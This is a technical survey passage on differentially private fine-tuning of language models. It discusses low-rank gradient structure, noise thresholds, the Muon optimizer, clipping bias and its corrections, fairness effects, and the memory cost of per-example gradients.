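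They then fine-tuned the model again, projecting the average clipped gradient onto the top 10, 20 or 100 directions but still adding noise to all 7 million. With 100 directions, the model recovered its original accuracy, so on this task the other directions contributed almost nothing useful to training. This was a diagnostic test, not a usable private method, because the 100 directions came from gradients without noise.

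The decay was still rapid when they left out the first 300 updates, whose gradients tend to be longer. It was also rapid in RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large, which had about 14 million and 50 million trained parameters, and in DistilGPT-2 on E2E, a task where the model writes restaurant descriptions from tables of facts.

The retraining result was more fragile. In the main experiment, the model classified a review by filling in a missing word, an ability it already had from pretraining. When Li, Liu and colleagues instead attached a new classifier with random initial weights, some runs restricted to 100 directions reached the original 90% accuracy, while others stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. They suspect that the random classifier caused the failures. If so, whether a few directions are enough depends on how closely the task matches pretraining.

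### From the measured decay to the theorem

An exponent of 0.6 does not show that the theorem's requirement of more than 0.5 is met, because the two exponents describe different quantities. The 0.6 applies to singular values, each of which measures the gradient along one direction, while the requirement applies to G_k, which limits the combined length of everything outside the first k directions.

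The root-mean-square length of the remainder is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared singular values beyond rank k. If the singular values kept falling as k^(−0.6) indefinitely, their squares would fall as k^(−1.2), the sum of the squares beyond k as k^(−0.2), and the length of the remainder only as k^(−0.1). Halving the remainder would then take about 1,000 times as many directions. For the remainder to fall faster than k^(−0.5), the singular values would have to fall faster than 1/k.

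The pattern can't continue past the 2,000th singular value, because 2,000 gradients have at most 2,000 nonzero singular values. If it held for all of them, the top 100 directions would contain about 80% of the total squared length, and the root-mean-square length of the remainder would still be about 45% of the full gradient's. The gradients would be strongly concentrated for a model with 7 million parameters, but far from confined to 100 directions.

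The measurement differs from the theorem in other ways. G_k is a bound over all parameter settings, while the experiment followed one training path, and the loss of a language model is not convex. On the other hand, each recorded gradient came from a random batch, and differences between batches may have added length in directions that the gradient over the full dataset lacks. Li, Liu and colleagues write that the experiments do not fully validate their condition, even near the end of training, and call for tests on more models and tasks.

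The condition may also be stricter than necessary. In a synthetic test with a convex loss, they estimated the center of 10,000 data points at ε = 2, giving the coordinates either equal weights or weights that fell as 1/√k or 1/k. The loss grew with the dimension when the weights were equal but stayed almost constant when they fell. By their formula for this problem, the coefficients in the two falling cases decline only as k^(−1/4) and k^(−1/2), which is too slow to meet the theorem's requirement. The DistilRoBERTa gradients could also fail the condition but still be concentrated enough for DP-SGD to work well.

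### Large gradients are not always useful ones

The idea that learning happens in a small subspace is older than its use in privacy research. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that the gradient soon moves into the few directions where the loss curves most, and that these directions change slowly. They suggested that most of the progress in training might happen in those directions.

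Later experiments in non-private training are evidence against this view. In *BSFA* (2025), updates restricted to the directions where the loss curves most stopped lowering the training loss, while updates restricted to all the other directions still lowered it. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same pattern when several machines train copies of a model and periodically average them. The gradient was strongly aligned with the most curved directions, yet training stalled or diverged when updates used only those directions. A likely reason is that SGD bounces between the sides of a steep valley in the loss, producing large gradients that mostly cancel out.

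This weakens any argument that infers a direction's importance for learning directly from the size of the gradient in that direction. It is less of a problem for the DistilRoBERTa result, because Li, Liu and colleagues retrained the model and checked its accuracy. They also used up to 100 directions taken from the gradients, while the main illustration in *BSFA* uses the two most curved directions. The spectra of RoBERTa-large and DistilGPT-2 are weaker evidence, because no retraining test was reported for them.

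A trainer who knew the useful directions could add noise only to those. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method of this kind, which extracts a subspace from the path of a full fine-tuning run, projects later gradients onto it, adds noise there and maps the result back to the full model.

But finding the subspace can itself reveal private data, so a fully private method must either protect that step or use public data. In *Privately Learning Subspaces*, Singhal and Steinke (2021) give an algorithm that finds k directions privately from a number of data points that doesn't depend on d. It works only if the variance drops abruptly after the kth direction, by a factor that grows as a power of d. They say that without such a drop, the number of data points must depend on d even when privacy isn't required. The DistilRoBERTa spectrum has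 no such drop. If variance falls as k^(−1.2), the 101st direction has about 99% as much variance as the 100th.

### How noise hides weak directions

DP-SGD also adds noise to the useful directions, and it can hide the weaker ones completely. Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, analyze this one layer at a time. The weights of a layer form a matrix, and so does their gradient. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each made from one column vector and one row vector, with a singular value that gives the pattern's strength. (In the DistilRoBERTa experiment, the singular values described 2,000 whole gradients stacked together. Dadsetan and Rudzicz cite that experiment as evidence of exponential decay within a layer's gradient, but the fitted curve was a power law for the stack.)

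Suppose the layer has p rows and q columns, and that the noise in each entry of the averaged gradient has standard deviation σC/B. Random matrix theory, which describes the singular values of large random matrices, gives a threshold of

(σC/B) · (pq)^(1/4).

If a pattern's singular value is below this threshold, the strongest patterns in the noisy matrix carry essentially no information about it. This result is exact only in the limit of very large matrices. In real layers, Dadsetan and Rudzicz found that the noisy gradient usually stays partly aligned with the clean one even when the signal is weak.

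A layer of 4,096 by 4,096 is common in models with about 7 billion parameters. With the B, C and σ of the running example, its threshold is 0.00078 × 64, or about 0.05, where 64 is the fourth root of 4,096². For comparison, the clipped average over the whole model has length at most 1. The table applies the formulas to patterns of different strengths. The last column is the squared cosine of the angle between the true column vector and its noisy version, where 1 means a perfect match.

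| Singular value without noise | Singular value with noise | Match with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.99 |

The noise in this layer has a total length of 3.2. A pattern of strength 0.10 is 32 times shorter, but the noise leaves most of its direction intact. A signal of the same total length spread evenly over thousands of patterns would be lost in the noise, so concentration in a few patterns does protect the gradient.

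The threshold still rises with layer size, but more slowly than the total length of the noise. For a 768 by 768 layer, the size of the smaller square matrices in GPT-2, the threshold is 0.022. The larger layer has 28 times as many parameters, but its threshold is only 2.3 times as high, while the noise is 5.3 times as long.

The threshold applies to recovering a pattern from a single noisy gradient. SGD adds up many gradients, and if a pattern keeps the same direction for several steps, it accumulates while the noise partly cancels. Averaging ten steps would lower the threshold in the large layer from 0.05 to about 0.016. Patterns below 0.05 can therefore still contribute to learning, but more slowly.

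### Removing some of the noise

Dadsetan and Rudzicz tested whether the distortion of the singular values slows training. Their method decomposes each layer's noisy gradient, discards the components that look like pure noise, and shrinks the others according to how unreliable they are. It modifies a layer only if the largest singular value is at least 2% above what noise alone would produce. It then rescales the gradient to its previous length, so the gain comes from a better direction rather than a different step size. These steps happen after the noise is added, so they don't weaken the privacy guarantee. They lengthened training by less than 1%.

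They compared it with standard private LoRA on four language-classification tasks, using RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large. The denoised runs needed 15.6% to 75.0% fewer steps to match the accuracy that standard training had reached at step 200. Some of the accuracy figures show why the range is so wide:

| Task and model | Step 200, standard | Step 200, denoised | Step 400, standard | Step 400, denoised |
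|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, base | 87.9 | 90.8 | 91.8 | 92.1 |
| MNLI, base | 41.1 | 71.2 | 77.0 | 79.9 |
| QNLI, base | 50.3 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 84.4 |
| QNLI, large | 83.2 | 85.1 | 88.8 | 88.4 |

In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question. At step 200 the gaps were very large because some standard runs had barely started to learn. By step 400, the largest gain among the eight pairs of task and model was 3.7 points, and on QNLI with RoBERTa-large the denoised run was slightly, but not significantly, behind.

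Results were similar for newer models after 50 steps of E2E training. Denoising raised BLEU from 23.2 to 37.4 for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and from 11.0 to 26.3 for a Llama model with 3 billion, but only from 40.0 to 40.9 for a Qwen model with 4 billion. Runs this short measure how fast the models learn early on, not how good they would eventually become. Noise in the singular values clearly slows private training, but there is much weaker evidence that it lowers final accuracy.

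### Orthogonalized updates

Muon, an optimizer introduced in 2024, changes the singular values more drastically. It keeps the patterns in the running average of a layer's gradients but sets all their singular values to about 1. This operation, called orthogonalization, gives weak patterns as much influence as strong ones, so in private training it can amplify noise as well as a weak signal.

Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, used effective rank to measure how widely noise spreads a gradient across directions. Effective rank is the square of the sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares. It equals r when r singular values are equal and the rest are zero. At ε = 4, noise raised the effective rank from about 11 to about 197. These figures come from WRN-16-4, an image-recognition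 network trained from scratch, so the gradients of language models may be more or less concentrated.

They predicted that orthogonalization would help only when the gap between the two largest singular values exceeds the largest singular value of the noise. For the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the gap would have to exceed 0.10. Larger batches reduce the noise, so the benefit should appear as the batch grows. It did on CIFAR-10, where increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096 raised the accuracy of the private version of Muon from 39.0% to 48.7%, while DP-SGD's accuracy barely changed (39.4% and 39.3%). On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, Muon was more accurate than DP-SGD only at the largest batch size, 8,192, and its best result (25.9%) was below DP-SGD's best (29.3%).

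Muon's advantage shrank in fine-tuning. When Shanmugam and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a pretrained image model, Muon did about as well as DP-Adam, the usual choice for language models. With LoRA, all the optimizers scored within 1.2 points of each other.

Few studies have tested this directly on language models, and their results conflict. Kim and Fan (2026), in *DP-Muon*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on E2E at four privacy levels and got a lower test loss with Muon than with Adam. *Inner Momentum for Differentially Private Muon* (2026) improves on that method's text quality by averaging each example's gradients over recent versions of the model before clipping. But Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, trained a GPT model with 30 million parameters and found Muon best only with small batches. DP-Adam was better near the batch size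 that worked best for private training. This nearly reverses the pattern in the image experiments.

Gaponov and colleagues also derive a result that fits poorly with the low-rank explanation. They compare the leading privacy terms in the error bounds for Muon and for normalized gradient descent, assuming that the loss is about equally smooth by both methods' measures. If a layer's gradient is spread evenly over r patterns, Muon's orthogonalization reduces the term by a factor of r^(1/4). If the gradient consists of a single pattern, orthogonalization increases the term by the same factor, which is 8 for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer. By this calculation, Muon should do worst on the concentrated gradients that are supposed to make private fine-tuning work. This has not been fairly tested, because none of their Muon experiments met the theorem's conditions on the noise.

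## The view that clipping pulls the gradient in the wrong direction

On this view, DP-SGD would do worse than ordinary training even without added noise. The effects of noise partly cancel over many steps, but clipping bias can push the average gradient in the same direction at every step. When it does, more training moves the model toward parameters that don't minimize the training loss.

### Examples where clipped training goes wrong

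Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, give an example with one parameter, x, and three data points at −3, −3 and 9. The loss on each point is half its squared distance from x, so the gradient is x minus the point. The average loss is lowest at the mean of the points, x = 1, where it equals 16.

At x = 1 the three gradients are 4, 4 and −8, which sum to zero. With C = 1, clipping turns them into 1, 1 and −1, and their average is 1/3. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so it moves left, away from the minimum. It settles at x = −2.5, where the two points at −3 contribute 0.5 each and the point at 9 contributes −1, clipped from −11.5. The loss there is 22.1.

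Clipped descent on these points settles at −3 + C/2 for any threshold C up to 8. A tiny threshold leaves it near −3, the median of the three points. At C = 8, descent reaches the mean and the bias is gone, because no gradient at the minimum is longer than 8. However, DP-SGD would have to add eight times as much noise as at C = 1.

Their second example has two points, at −3 and 3, again with C = 1. For every x from −2 to 2, one gradient is at least 1 and the other is at most −1, so they clip to 1 and −1 and cancel. Every point in that interval is therefore stationary under clipped gradient descent, even though the loss is 6.5 at x = 2 and 4.5 at the minimum, x = 0.

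The stationary region can even be infinite. *Clip21* (Khirirat, Horváth and colleagues, 2023) describes a pair of losses whose gradients point in opposite directions and both grow in size with x. If the gradients are 3x and −x, their average is x and the minimum is at 0. With C = 1, the clipped gradients cancel for every x above 1. Training that starts at x = 100 never moves, although the true gradient there is 100.

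### How far from the minimum training can stop

Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, worked out how large this error can be. Their result depends on the gradient spread s, which is the standard deviation of the per-example gradients around their mean. Over K steps of clipped SGD without privacy noise, the smallest expected length of the true gradient is at most of order

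min(s, s²/C) + s√(ηh) + √(Δ/(ηK)) + Δ/(ηKC).

Here η is the learning rate, h is the greatest curvature of the loss, and Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. A smaller learning rate shrinks the second term, and more steps shrink the last two. The first term contains neither η nor K, so neither a smaller learning rate nor more steps can reduce it. In tests on logistic regression and on a quadratic loss with skewed noise, lowering the learning rate brought ordinary SGD closer to zero gradient but did not help clipped SGD.

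In the three-point example, s is about 5.7, so with C = 1 the first term is also about 5.7. The true gradient at the stopping point has length 3.5. Khirirat and colleagues' example does not contradict the bound, because the spread in their example grows with x.

The bound is tight up to a constant factor. For any threshold C up to 2s, Koloskova and colleagues construct a problem where the gradient at every stopping point is at least s/12 long. For larger thresholds, the minimum length is s²/(6C). In the construction for small thresholds, about 7% of the examples pull the parameter toward a different value than the rest do. Clipping shortens their gradients, so training ends closer to the value for the other examples than it should.

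These are worst cases. If every per-example gradient always stays within a certain distance of the mean, a threshold above that distance removes the bias at the minimum, as C = 8 did above. But a single outlier can make that distance very large.

The result extends to DP-SGD, where privacy noise adds further terms. Larger batches reduce sampling error, but the clipping term stays the same because DP-SGD clips each example's gradient before averaging.

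### Why clipping the average is different

If a trainer clips only the average gradient over the whole dataset, its direction stays correct, because clipping multiplies it by a positive number. Near a minimum, the average gradient is shorter than C, so clipping no longer has any effect. Koloskova and colleagues show that this kind of clipping mainly slows early training. For losses in general, the slowdown is only a constant factor if C is at least as large as the gradient length at which the trainer plans to stop.

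If DP-SGD clipped the average gradient instead of each record's gradient, it would need noise 2,048 times as large for the same σ in the running example. One record with an enormous gradient could reverse the direction of the average, moving the clipped result by up to 2C. When DP-SGD clips each gradient before averaging, one record moves the average by at most C/B.

### The reply from symmetry

Chen and colleagues also offer a reason why clipping may do little harm in practice. If each per-example gradient is the true gradient ∇L plus a deviation u, and u and −u are equally likely, then the gradients come in pairs, ∇L + u and ∇L − u. If one member of a pair points away from the true gradient, the other points toward it and is at least as long. Clipping preserves both directions and cannot make the longer one shorter than the other. The sum of each clipped pair therefore still points toward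 the true gradient or, at worst, is zero.

Their theorem turns this into a lower bound. The expected dot product of the true gradient with a clipped gradient is at least

‖∇L‖ · min(‖∇L‖, ¾C) · Pr(‖u‖ < C/4).

The last factor, the probability that a deviation is shorter than C/4, can make the bound zero even when the deviations are symmetric. In the example with points at −3 and 3, the deviations are 3 and −3. Neither is shorter than C/4, so the bound is zero, and clipped descent makes no progress. More generally, once the true gradient is shorter than ¾C, this probability can't exceed the share of gradients that clipping leaves unchanged, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing if nearly all gradients exceed the threshold.

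The effect may still be mild when there are many parameters. Suppose the deviations all have the same length r, point equally often in every direction, and are much longer than both C and the true gradient. To a first approximation, the average clipped gradient is then the true gradient multiplied by (C/r)(1 − 1/d). With one parameter (d = 1), this factor is zero, as in the example. With millions of parameters, it is almost C/r, so clipping shortens the average without turning it. Real deviations favor some directions, and clipping shrinks the true gradient more along those, so it still turns the average somewhat.

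To check for symmetry, Chen and colleagues trained two small convolutional networks with DP-SGD, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, using C = 1 and σ = 1.1. Gradients have too many dimensions to inspect directly, so they projected them onto random planes and plotted the results. The plots were lopsided before training and became more symmetric as it went on. For MNIST, all eight projections they examined after the ninth pass through the data seemed roughly symmetric.

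This test is weak because random two-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data tend to look bell-shaped even when the data are not symmetric. The lopsided plots before training show that the method can detect some asymmetry, but it may miss other asymmetry.

They also plotted the cosine of the angle between each per-example gradient and the true gradient, and found the values roughly symmetric around zero. But when every gradient is longer than C, the progress of a step is proportional to the average cosine, so perfect symmetry would mean no progress. Progress depends on a small surplus of positive values, which is hard to see in a histogram.

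Neither network processed language. Chen and colleagues note that in earlier work on LSTMs, an older kind of language model, a clipping threshold near 10 worked best, whereas about 1 worked well for their image networks. They suggest that the gradients of some models may be less symmetric.

### Choosing the threshold

The choice of clipping threshold C is usually described as a trade-off. A high threshold requires more noise, because the noise has standard deviation σC, and a low threshold causes more bias. Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026) describe the choice this way in *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* and add that it also affects training stability. This account is correct for high and moderate thresholds, but the trade-off changes once C is low enough to clip every gradient.

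Dividing the noisy sum of gradients by C shows why. The noise then has standard deviation σ for every choice of C, and an example with gradient g contributes g · min(1/C, 1/‖g‖). The table gives the length of this contribution for three gradients of different lengths.

| Threshold C | Gradient of length 0.5 | Gradient of length 2 | Gradient of length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 |
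| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Lowering the clipping threshold C never weakens an example's gradient relative to the noise. At C = 10 the shortest gradient is tiny compared with the noise, while at C = 0.5 it counts as much as the longest. But the contributions then no longer reflect the gradients' lengths, which causes the bias.

Below C = 0.5, lowering C only shrinks the clipped gradients and the noise in proportion, so the update in plain SGD shrinks by the same factor. Cutting C from 0.1 to 0.01 while multiplying the learning rate by ten therefore gives exactly the same update. With Adam, the learning rate needs almost no adjustment, because Adam rescales each parameter's gradient.

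This helps to explain why Li and colleagues got their best language models with thresholds so low that they clipped almost every gradient throughout training. That result would be surprising if bias were the main problem. With such low thresholds, DP-SGD uses only the direction of each gradient, so by the usual account the bias should be near its worst. A higher threshold would probably have reduced the bias by too little to make up for the extra noise.

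The finding does not show that the bias is harmless. Every threshold in that comparison was tested with noise, so the result shows which threshold was the best compromise but does not measure how much clipping alone reduces accuracy. Dadsetan and Rudzicz compared clipping alone with clipping plus noise and found that noise raised the loss further at every threshold they tried, from 0.1 to 10.

Searching for a good threshold also uses part of the privacy budget with each trial run on the private data, as *DP-LAC* (2026) points out. The best threshold for one dataset may not suit another.

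### Feeding the error back

Several methods try to remove the bias instead of balancing it against noise. Error feedback stores what clipping removes and adds it back in later steps. *Differentially Private SGD Without Clipping Bias* (Zhang, Bu and colleagues, 2023) introduces one such method, DiceSGD. It keeps one extra vector e, which starts at zero, and clips gradients with threshold C₁ and e with threshold C₂. Each step goes as follows.

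1. Clip every per-example gradient to C₁ and average the results.
2. Clip e to C₂ and add it to this average. Call the sum v.
3. Add noise to v and update the parameters.
4. Add the average unclipped gradient to e, then subtract v.

Training can settle only where v averages zero, since otherwise the parameters would keep moving. The vector e must also stop changing, which requires the average unclipped gradient to equal v, so the true gradient must be zero. In the example with points at −3, −3 and 9, the clipped gradients at x = 1 average 1/3. DiceSGD can stay there with e = −1/3, which cancels the bias. Such an e always exists if C₂ is at least C₁, because the average of the clipped gradients is never longer than C₁.

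The correction requires more noise to keep the same privacy guarantee. The vector e holds unclipped gradients, so one unusual record can change it greatly, and its clipped version can change by as much as 2C₂. According to Zhang and colleagues, the noise increases by a constant factor that depends on the threshold for e. Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Clipping*, object that the correction adds variance and that storing past errors takes extra memory and computation.

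Zhang and colleagues tested DiceSGD by fine-tuning ViT-small, a pretrained image model, at ε = 2, and GPT-2 on E2E at ε = 8. The image rows show accuracy in percent, and the last row shows BLEU.

| Task | Threshold | DP-SGD | DiceSGD | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 95.2 | 97.4 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 94.5 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 79.0 | 86.3 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 78.9 | 86.5 | 92.0 |
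| E2E | 1 | 56.8 | 62.6 | 70.4 |

On CIFAR-100, DiceSGD recovered more than half the accuracy that DP-SGD lost, even though DiceSGD adds more noise. If this result holds up, clipping bias caused much of the loss on that task. But for the image tasks, the search for each method's learning rate covered only three values, a factor of ten apart, so the DP-SGD baseline may have been weak.

On GPT-2, DiceSGD scores about the same as Li and colleagues did on this task with well-tuned DP-Adam at ε = 3, a stricter privacy guarantee. This is direct evidence that the DP-SGD baseline was weak, and better tuning alone might have closed its gap to DiceSGD.

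Khirirat and colleagues' method, Clip21, applies a different kind of error feedback to training across several machines. Each machine keeps a running estimate of its own gradient. At every step it clips the difference between the current gradient and the estimate, then adds the clipped difference to the estimate. If the gradient stayed fixed, the estimate would move toward it by the clipping threshold C at each step until the two matched exactly. With C = 1, an initial error of length 10 would take ten steps to eliminate. Gradients change during training, but Khirirat and colleagues prove that, without noise, the method still converges at the same rate as ordinary gradient descent.

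Clip21 suits a small number of machines that each compute a full gradient on their own data. If it were applied to single examples, it would have to store a gradient estimate for each one. For GPT-2 and the 130,000 entries of Persona-Chat, that would be 16 trillion numbers, or 65 terabytes at four bytes each. A version with privacy noise converges only to within a distance of the minimum that depends on the noise.

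### Adding noise before clipping

As a simpler correction, Chen and colleagues propose adding random noise to each gradient before clipping it. In the example with points at −3 and 3, the gradients at x = 1 are 4 and −2. The noise will sometimes raise the −2 above −1, where clipping no longer changes it, and will less often lower the 4 below 1. The average clipped gradient then becomes positive, which is the right direction. If the noise has standard deviation k per coordinate, the bias term in their theorem falls in proportion to s²/k².

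This noise provides no privacy by itself, so DP-SGD must still add the usual noise after clipping. The method reduces bias but makes training slower and more erratic. Chen and colleagues showed that it works on their two small examples and on a synthetic problem with ten parameters, where plain clipped DP-SGD converged to the wrong solution.

The guarantee is unlikely to carry over to language models in this form, because it depends on the added noise vector often being shorter than C/4. With 125 million parameters, a standard deviation of just 0.001 per coordinate gives a noise vector of length about 11. If C = 1, C/4 is only 0.25, so the guarantee would be practically useless.

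### Adaptive thresholds

Adaptive clipping changes C during training. Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *SoftAdaClip*, describe the standard version, which Galen Andrew and colleagues proposed in 2021. At each step the algorithm counts the share of gradients shorter than C and adds noise to the count, since the count also reveals something about the data. It then multiplies C by

exp(−a(b − γ)),

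where b is the noisy share, γ is the target share and a sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of one half, a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, too many gradients are below the threshold, so C falls by about 6%.

Partohaghighi and colleagues adjust the clipping threshold C without counting gradients. From time to time, their algorithm fits a power law to the largest eigenvalues computed from one of the model's weight matrices, then raises or lowers C to keep the exponent near 4. The adjustment depends only on the weights, which are already differentially private, so it uses no privacy budget. They report better accuracy on image and tabular data than with a fixed threshold.

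*DP-LAC* adapts the clipping threshold C when fine-tuning language models in a federated setting, where the training data stay with many separate clients. In a test with 1,000 clients that counted the privacy loss from tuning, it outperformed earlier adaptive methods by 6.6% on average. Much of the benefit of such methods comes from avoiding a search for C. They still clip gradients, so they don't remove the bias.

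Soleymani and colleagues compared a fixed clipping threshold with an adaptive one on text. They trained a classifier on top of ClinicalBERT, a pretrained medical language model, to predict from hospital notes how long a patient stayed. At ε = 8, accuracy was 67.0% with C fixed at 0.1 and 74.2% with an adaptive threshold. Without privacy it was 87.2%. The gain from the adaptive threshold is large, but they tested only one fixed threshold and kept ClinicalBERT's pretrained layers frozen.

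### Automatic clipping by normalization

If the best threshold clips nearly everything, one can drop the threshold and give every gradient about the same length. *Automatic Clipping* (2022) introduced this approach. In its common form, called AUTO-S, it replaces g with

g / (‖g‖ + γ),

where γ is a small positive number such as 0.01 (unrelated to the target share above). The result is always shorter than 1, so the privacy analysis is the same as for C = 1. A gradient of length 10 ends up with length 0.999, one of length 1 with 0.99, and one of length 0.01 with 0.5. The constant γ therefore preserves some information about the size of very short gradients.

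Normalization makes tuning easier but does not correct the bias. In the example with points at −3 and 3, the normalized gradients at x = 1 average about 0.001, while the true gradient is 1, so descent now moves in the right direction but extremely slowly.

Xu and colleagues compared AUTO-S with clipping at a fixed threshold and with two methods meant to reduce the harm from clipping. DP-PSAC rescales gradients by a different formula. Their own method, curvature-aware clipping, uses earlier noisy gradients to estimate how large each coordinate of the gradient tends to be. It then clips coordinates with large gradients less strictly than the others and adds more noise to them, keeping the total noise variance unchanged.

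They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base at ε = 8, five times with each method. The table gives the average accuracy in percent. The QQP task is to recognize whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Task | Fixed threshold | AUTO-S | DP-PSAC | Curvature-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 80.43 | 80.31 | 80.54 | 80.58 |
| QQP | 85.58 | 85.40 | 85.63 | 85.64 |
| QNLI | 85.79 | 86.10 | 85.88 | 86.29 |
| SST-2 | 89.38 | 89.42 | 89.51 | 89.54 |

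All the methods score within half a point of clipping at a fixed threshold, and most of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. AUTO-S therefore removes the need to choose C with almost no loss of accuracy. The results are also evidence against clipping bias as a main cause of the accuracy loss on these tasks, since changing how gradients are clipped made so little difference. Clipping bias could still be a main cause, because curvature-aware clipping minimizes an upper bound on the bias and may leave most of the bias in place. Curvature-aware clipping produced a larger gain, 1.3 points, for an image network on ImageNette, a small set of photographs.

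### Groups with longer gradients

Clipping affects examples with large gradients more than those with small ones. Suppose a tenth of the examples have gradients of length 10, all pointing one way, and the rest have gradients of length 1, all pointing another way. Before clipping, the smaller group contributes a vector of length 1.0 to the average, and the larger group contributes one of length 0.9. Clipping with C = 1 reduces the smaller group's contribution to 0.1 and leaves the larger group's unchanged.

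Examples that are rare or hard to learn often have long gradients, which clipping shortens most, so researchers have worried since at least 2019 that DP-SGD harms underrepresented groups most. Soleymani and colleagues saw signs of this mechanism in the hospital notes. The combined gradient was 18% longer for non-White patients than for White patients before clipping, and slightly shorter afterward.

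SoftAdaClip combines the adaptive threshold with a smooth version of clipping that multiplies each gradient by tanh(C/‖g‖). Ordinary clipping shortens all gradients longer than C to length C, while the smooth version is meant to keep some difference between long and very long ones. It does little to keep that difference, since with C = 1, gradients of lengths 20 and 1,000 both end up with a length of almost exactly 1. Compared with ordinary clipping, it mainly changes gradients near the threshold, shrinking one of length 1 to 0.76.

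They tested it at ε = 8 on the hospital notes, on records from intensive care units, and on census data used to predict income. For the income data, they used a simple network and a more complex one. The gap is the absolute difference in loss between two groups, such as men and women, averaged over the pairs of groups and over five runs. The table shows changes relative to DP-SGD with a fixed threshold.

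| Data and threshold | Change in gap | Change in total test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes, C = 0.1 | −25% | −31% |
| Intensive care, C = 0.1 | −53% | −48% |
| Income, complex network, C = 0.1 | −38% | −36% |
| Income, simple network, C = 0.1 | +12% | +31% |
| Income, simple network, C = 0.05 | −79% | −62% |
| Income, simple network, C = 0.01 | −87% | −71% |

The 87% figure highlighted in the paper's abstract comes from a setting where the baseline had failed. DP-SGD with a fixed threshold of C = 0.01 had an F1 score of 0.01 on the income data (1 is perfect), so it found almost none of the high earners. This failure also shows that very low thresholds are not always safe.

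In most rows the gap shrank by about as much as the total loss, so SoftAdaClip seems to have narrowed it by training better models overall. Most of the improvement also seems to come from the adaptive threshold. When Soleymani and colleagues used smooth clipping with a fixed threshold, the gap narrowed in 6 of 13 comparisons and widened in 7.

In the hospital notes, DP-SGD's average loss was 822 for men and 812 for women, a difference of 10, but the reported gap was 49. The gap is the average of the absolute differences in each run, so it can exceed 10 only if men had the higher loss in some runs and women in others. Much of the gap therefore reflects variation between runs, not a lasting disadvantage for one group. In the income data, men consistently had longer gradients and higher losses than women, although the sample had about equal numbers of each. But men's loss was already 1.8 times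 women's in the model trained without privacy.

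## The view that per-example gradients are the limiting cost

DP-SGD needs the length of every example's gradient, and ordinary training never computes each example's gradient separately. Finding these lengths takes extra memory and time, but the amount used doesn't affect the update. Two programs that use the same batch, clipping threshold C and random noise produce the same model, even if one needs a hundred times as much memory. High memory and time requirements can lower accuracy only indirectly, by leading a developer to use a smaller model, fewer steps or a smaller batch, even though private training works best with large batches.

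*Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) describes computing and clipping per-example gradients as the primary bottleneck, particularly for models with billions of parameters. Developers of large models may run into this limit before any other.

### One gradient or a thousand

Each training step starts with a forward pass, which runs the batch through the model's layers and computes the loss. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first, computing how the loss changes with each layer's outputs and then with its weights. Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, which multiply each token's input vector by a weight matrix.

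A graphics processor (GPU) computes the gradient for a weight matrix with one large matrix multiplication, which sums the contributions of all tokens in all examples. The result is the same size as the weight matrix regardless of batch size, and the GPU never stores any single example's gradient.

DP-SGD can't start from this sum, because it has to clip each gradient before adding it to the others. A naive implementation therefore stores all B gradients. In the running example, one gradient takes up 0.5 GB when stored as 32-bit numbers, and the batch takes up 512 GB. The GPUs in most of the experiments below have between 24 and 80 GB of memory. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one gradient takes up 28 GB and the batch about 28.7 TB, which would fill about 360 of the 80 GB GPUs.

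Ordinary training with Adam stores four numbers per parameter: the weight, the summed gradient and two running averages. These take 2 GB for GPT-2 and 112 GB for the 7-billion-parameter model. Ordinary and differentially private training also both store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs.

### Splitting the batch

A program can avoid storing all 1,024 gradients at once by splitting the batch into small pieces. For each piece, it computes and clips each example's gradient, adds the results to a running total and discards the individual gradients. After the last piece, it adds noise to the total once and updates the parameters. In the running example, processing 8 examples at a time takes 4 GB for per-example gradients and 128 rounds of computation, while processing one at a time takes 0.5 GB and 1,024 rounds.

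TensorFlow Privacy, an early library for private training, ran a separate backward pass for each example. This doesn't change the amount of arithmetic, but GPUs get their speed from doing many calculations at once, so processing one example at a time leaves much of the processor idle. *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites a test in which a small recurrent network with about 600,000 parameters trained 1,000 times more slowly with this library than without privacy.

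Splitting the batch also can't reduce the memory below what one per-example gradient needs. For the 7-billion-parameter model, one per-example gradient, the running total, the weights and Adam's two averages take 140 GB, before counting activations.

### Fast gradient clipping

Clipping scales each gradient by a factor that depends only on the gradient's length, and a program can compute that length without holding the whole gradient in memory. The squared length of a vector is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts, so the program can work on one layer at a time. Lee and Kifer (2020) built a method on this fact in *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping*.

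1. Run the forward pass and start a backward pass.
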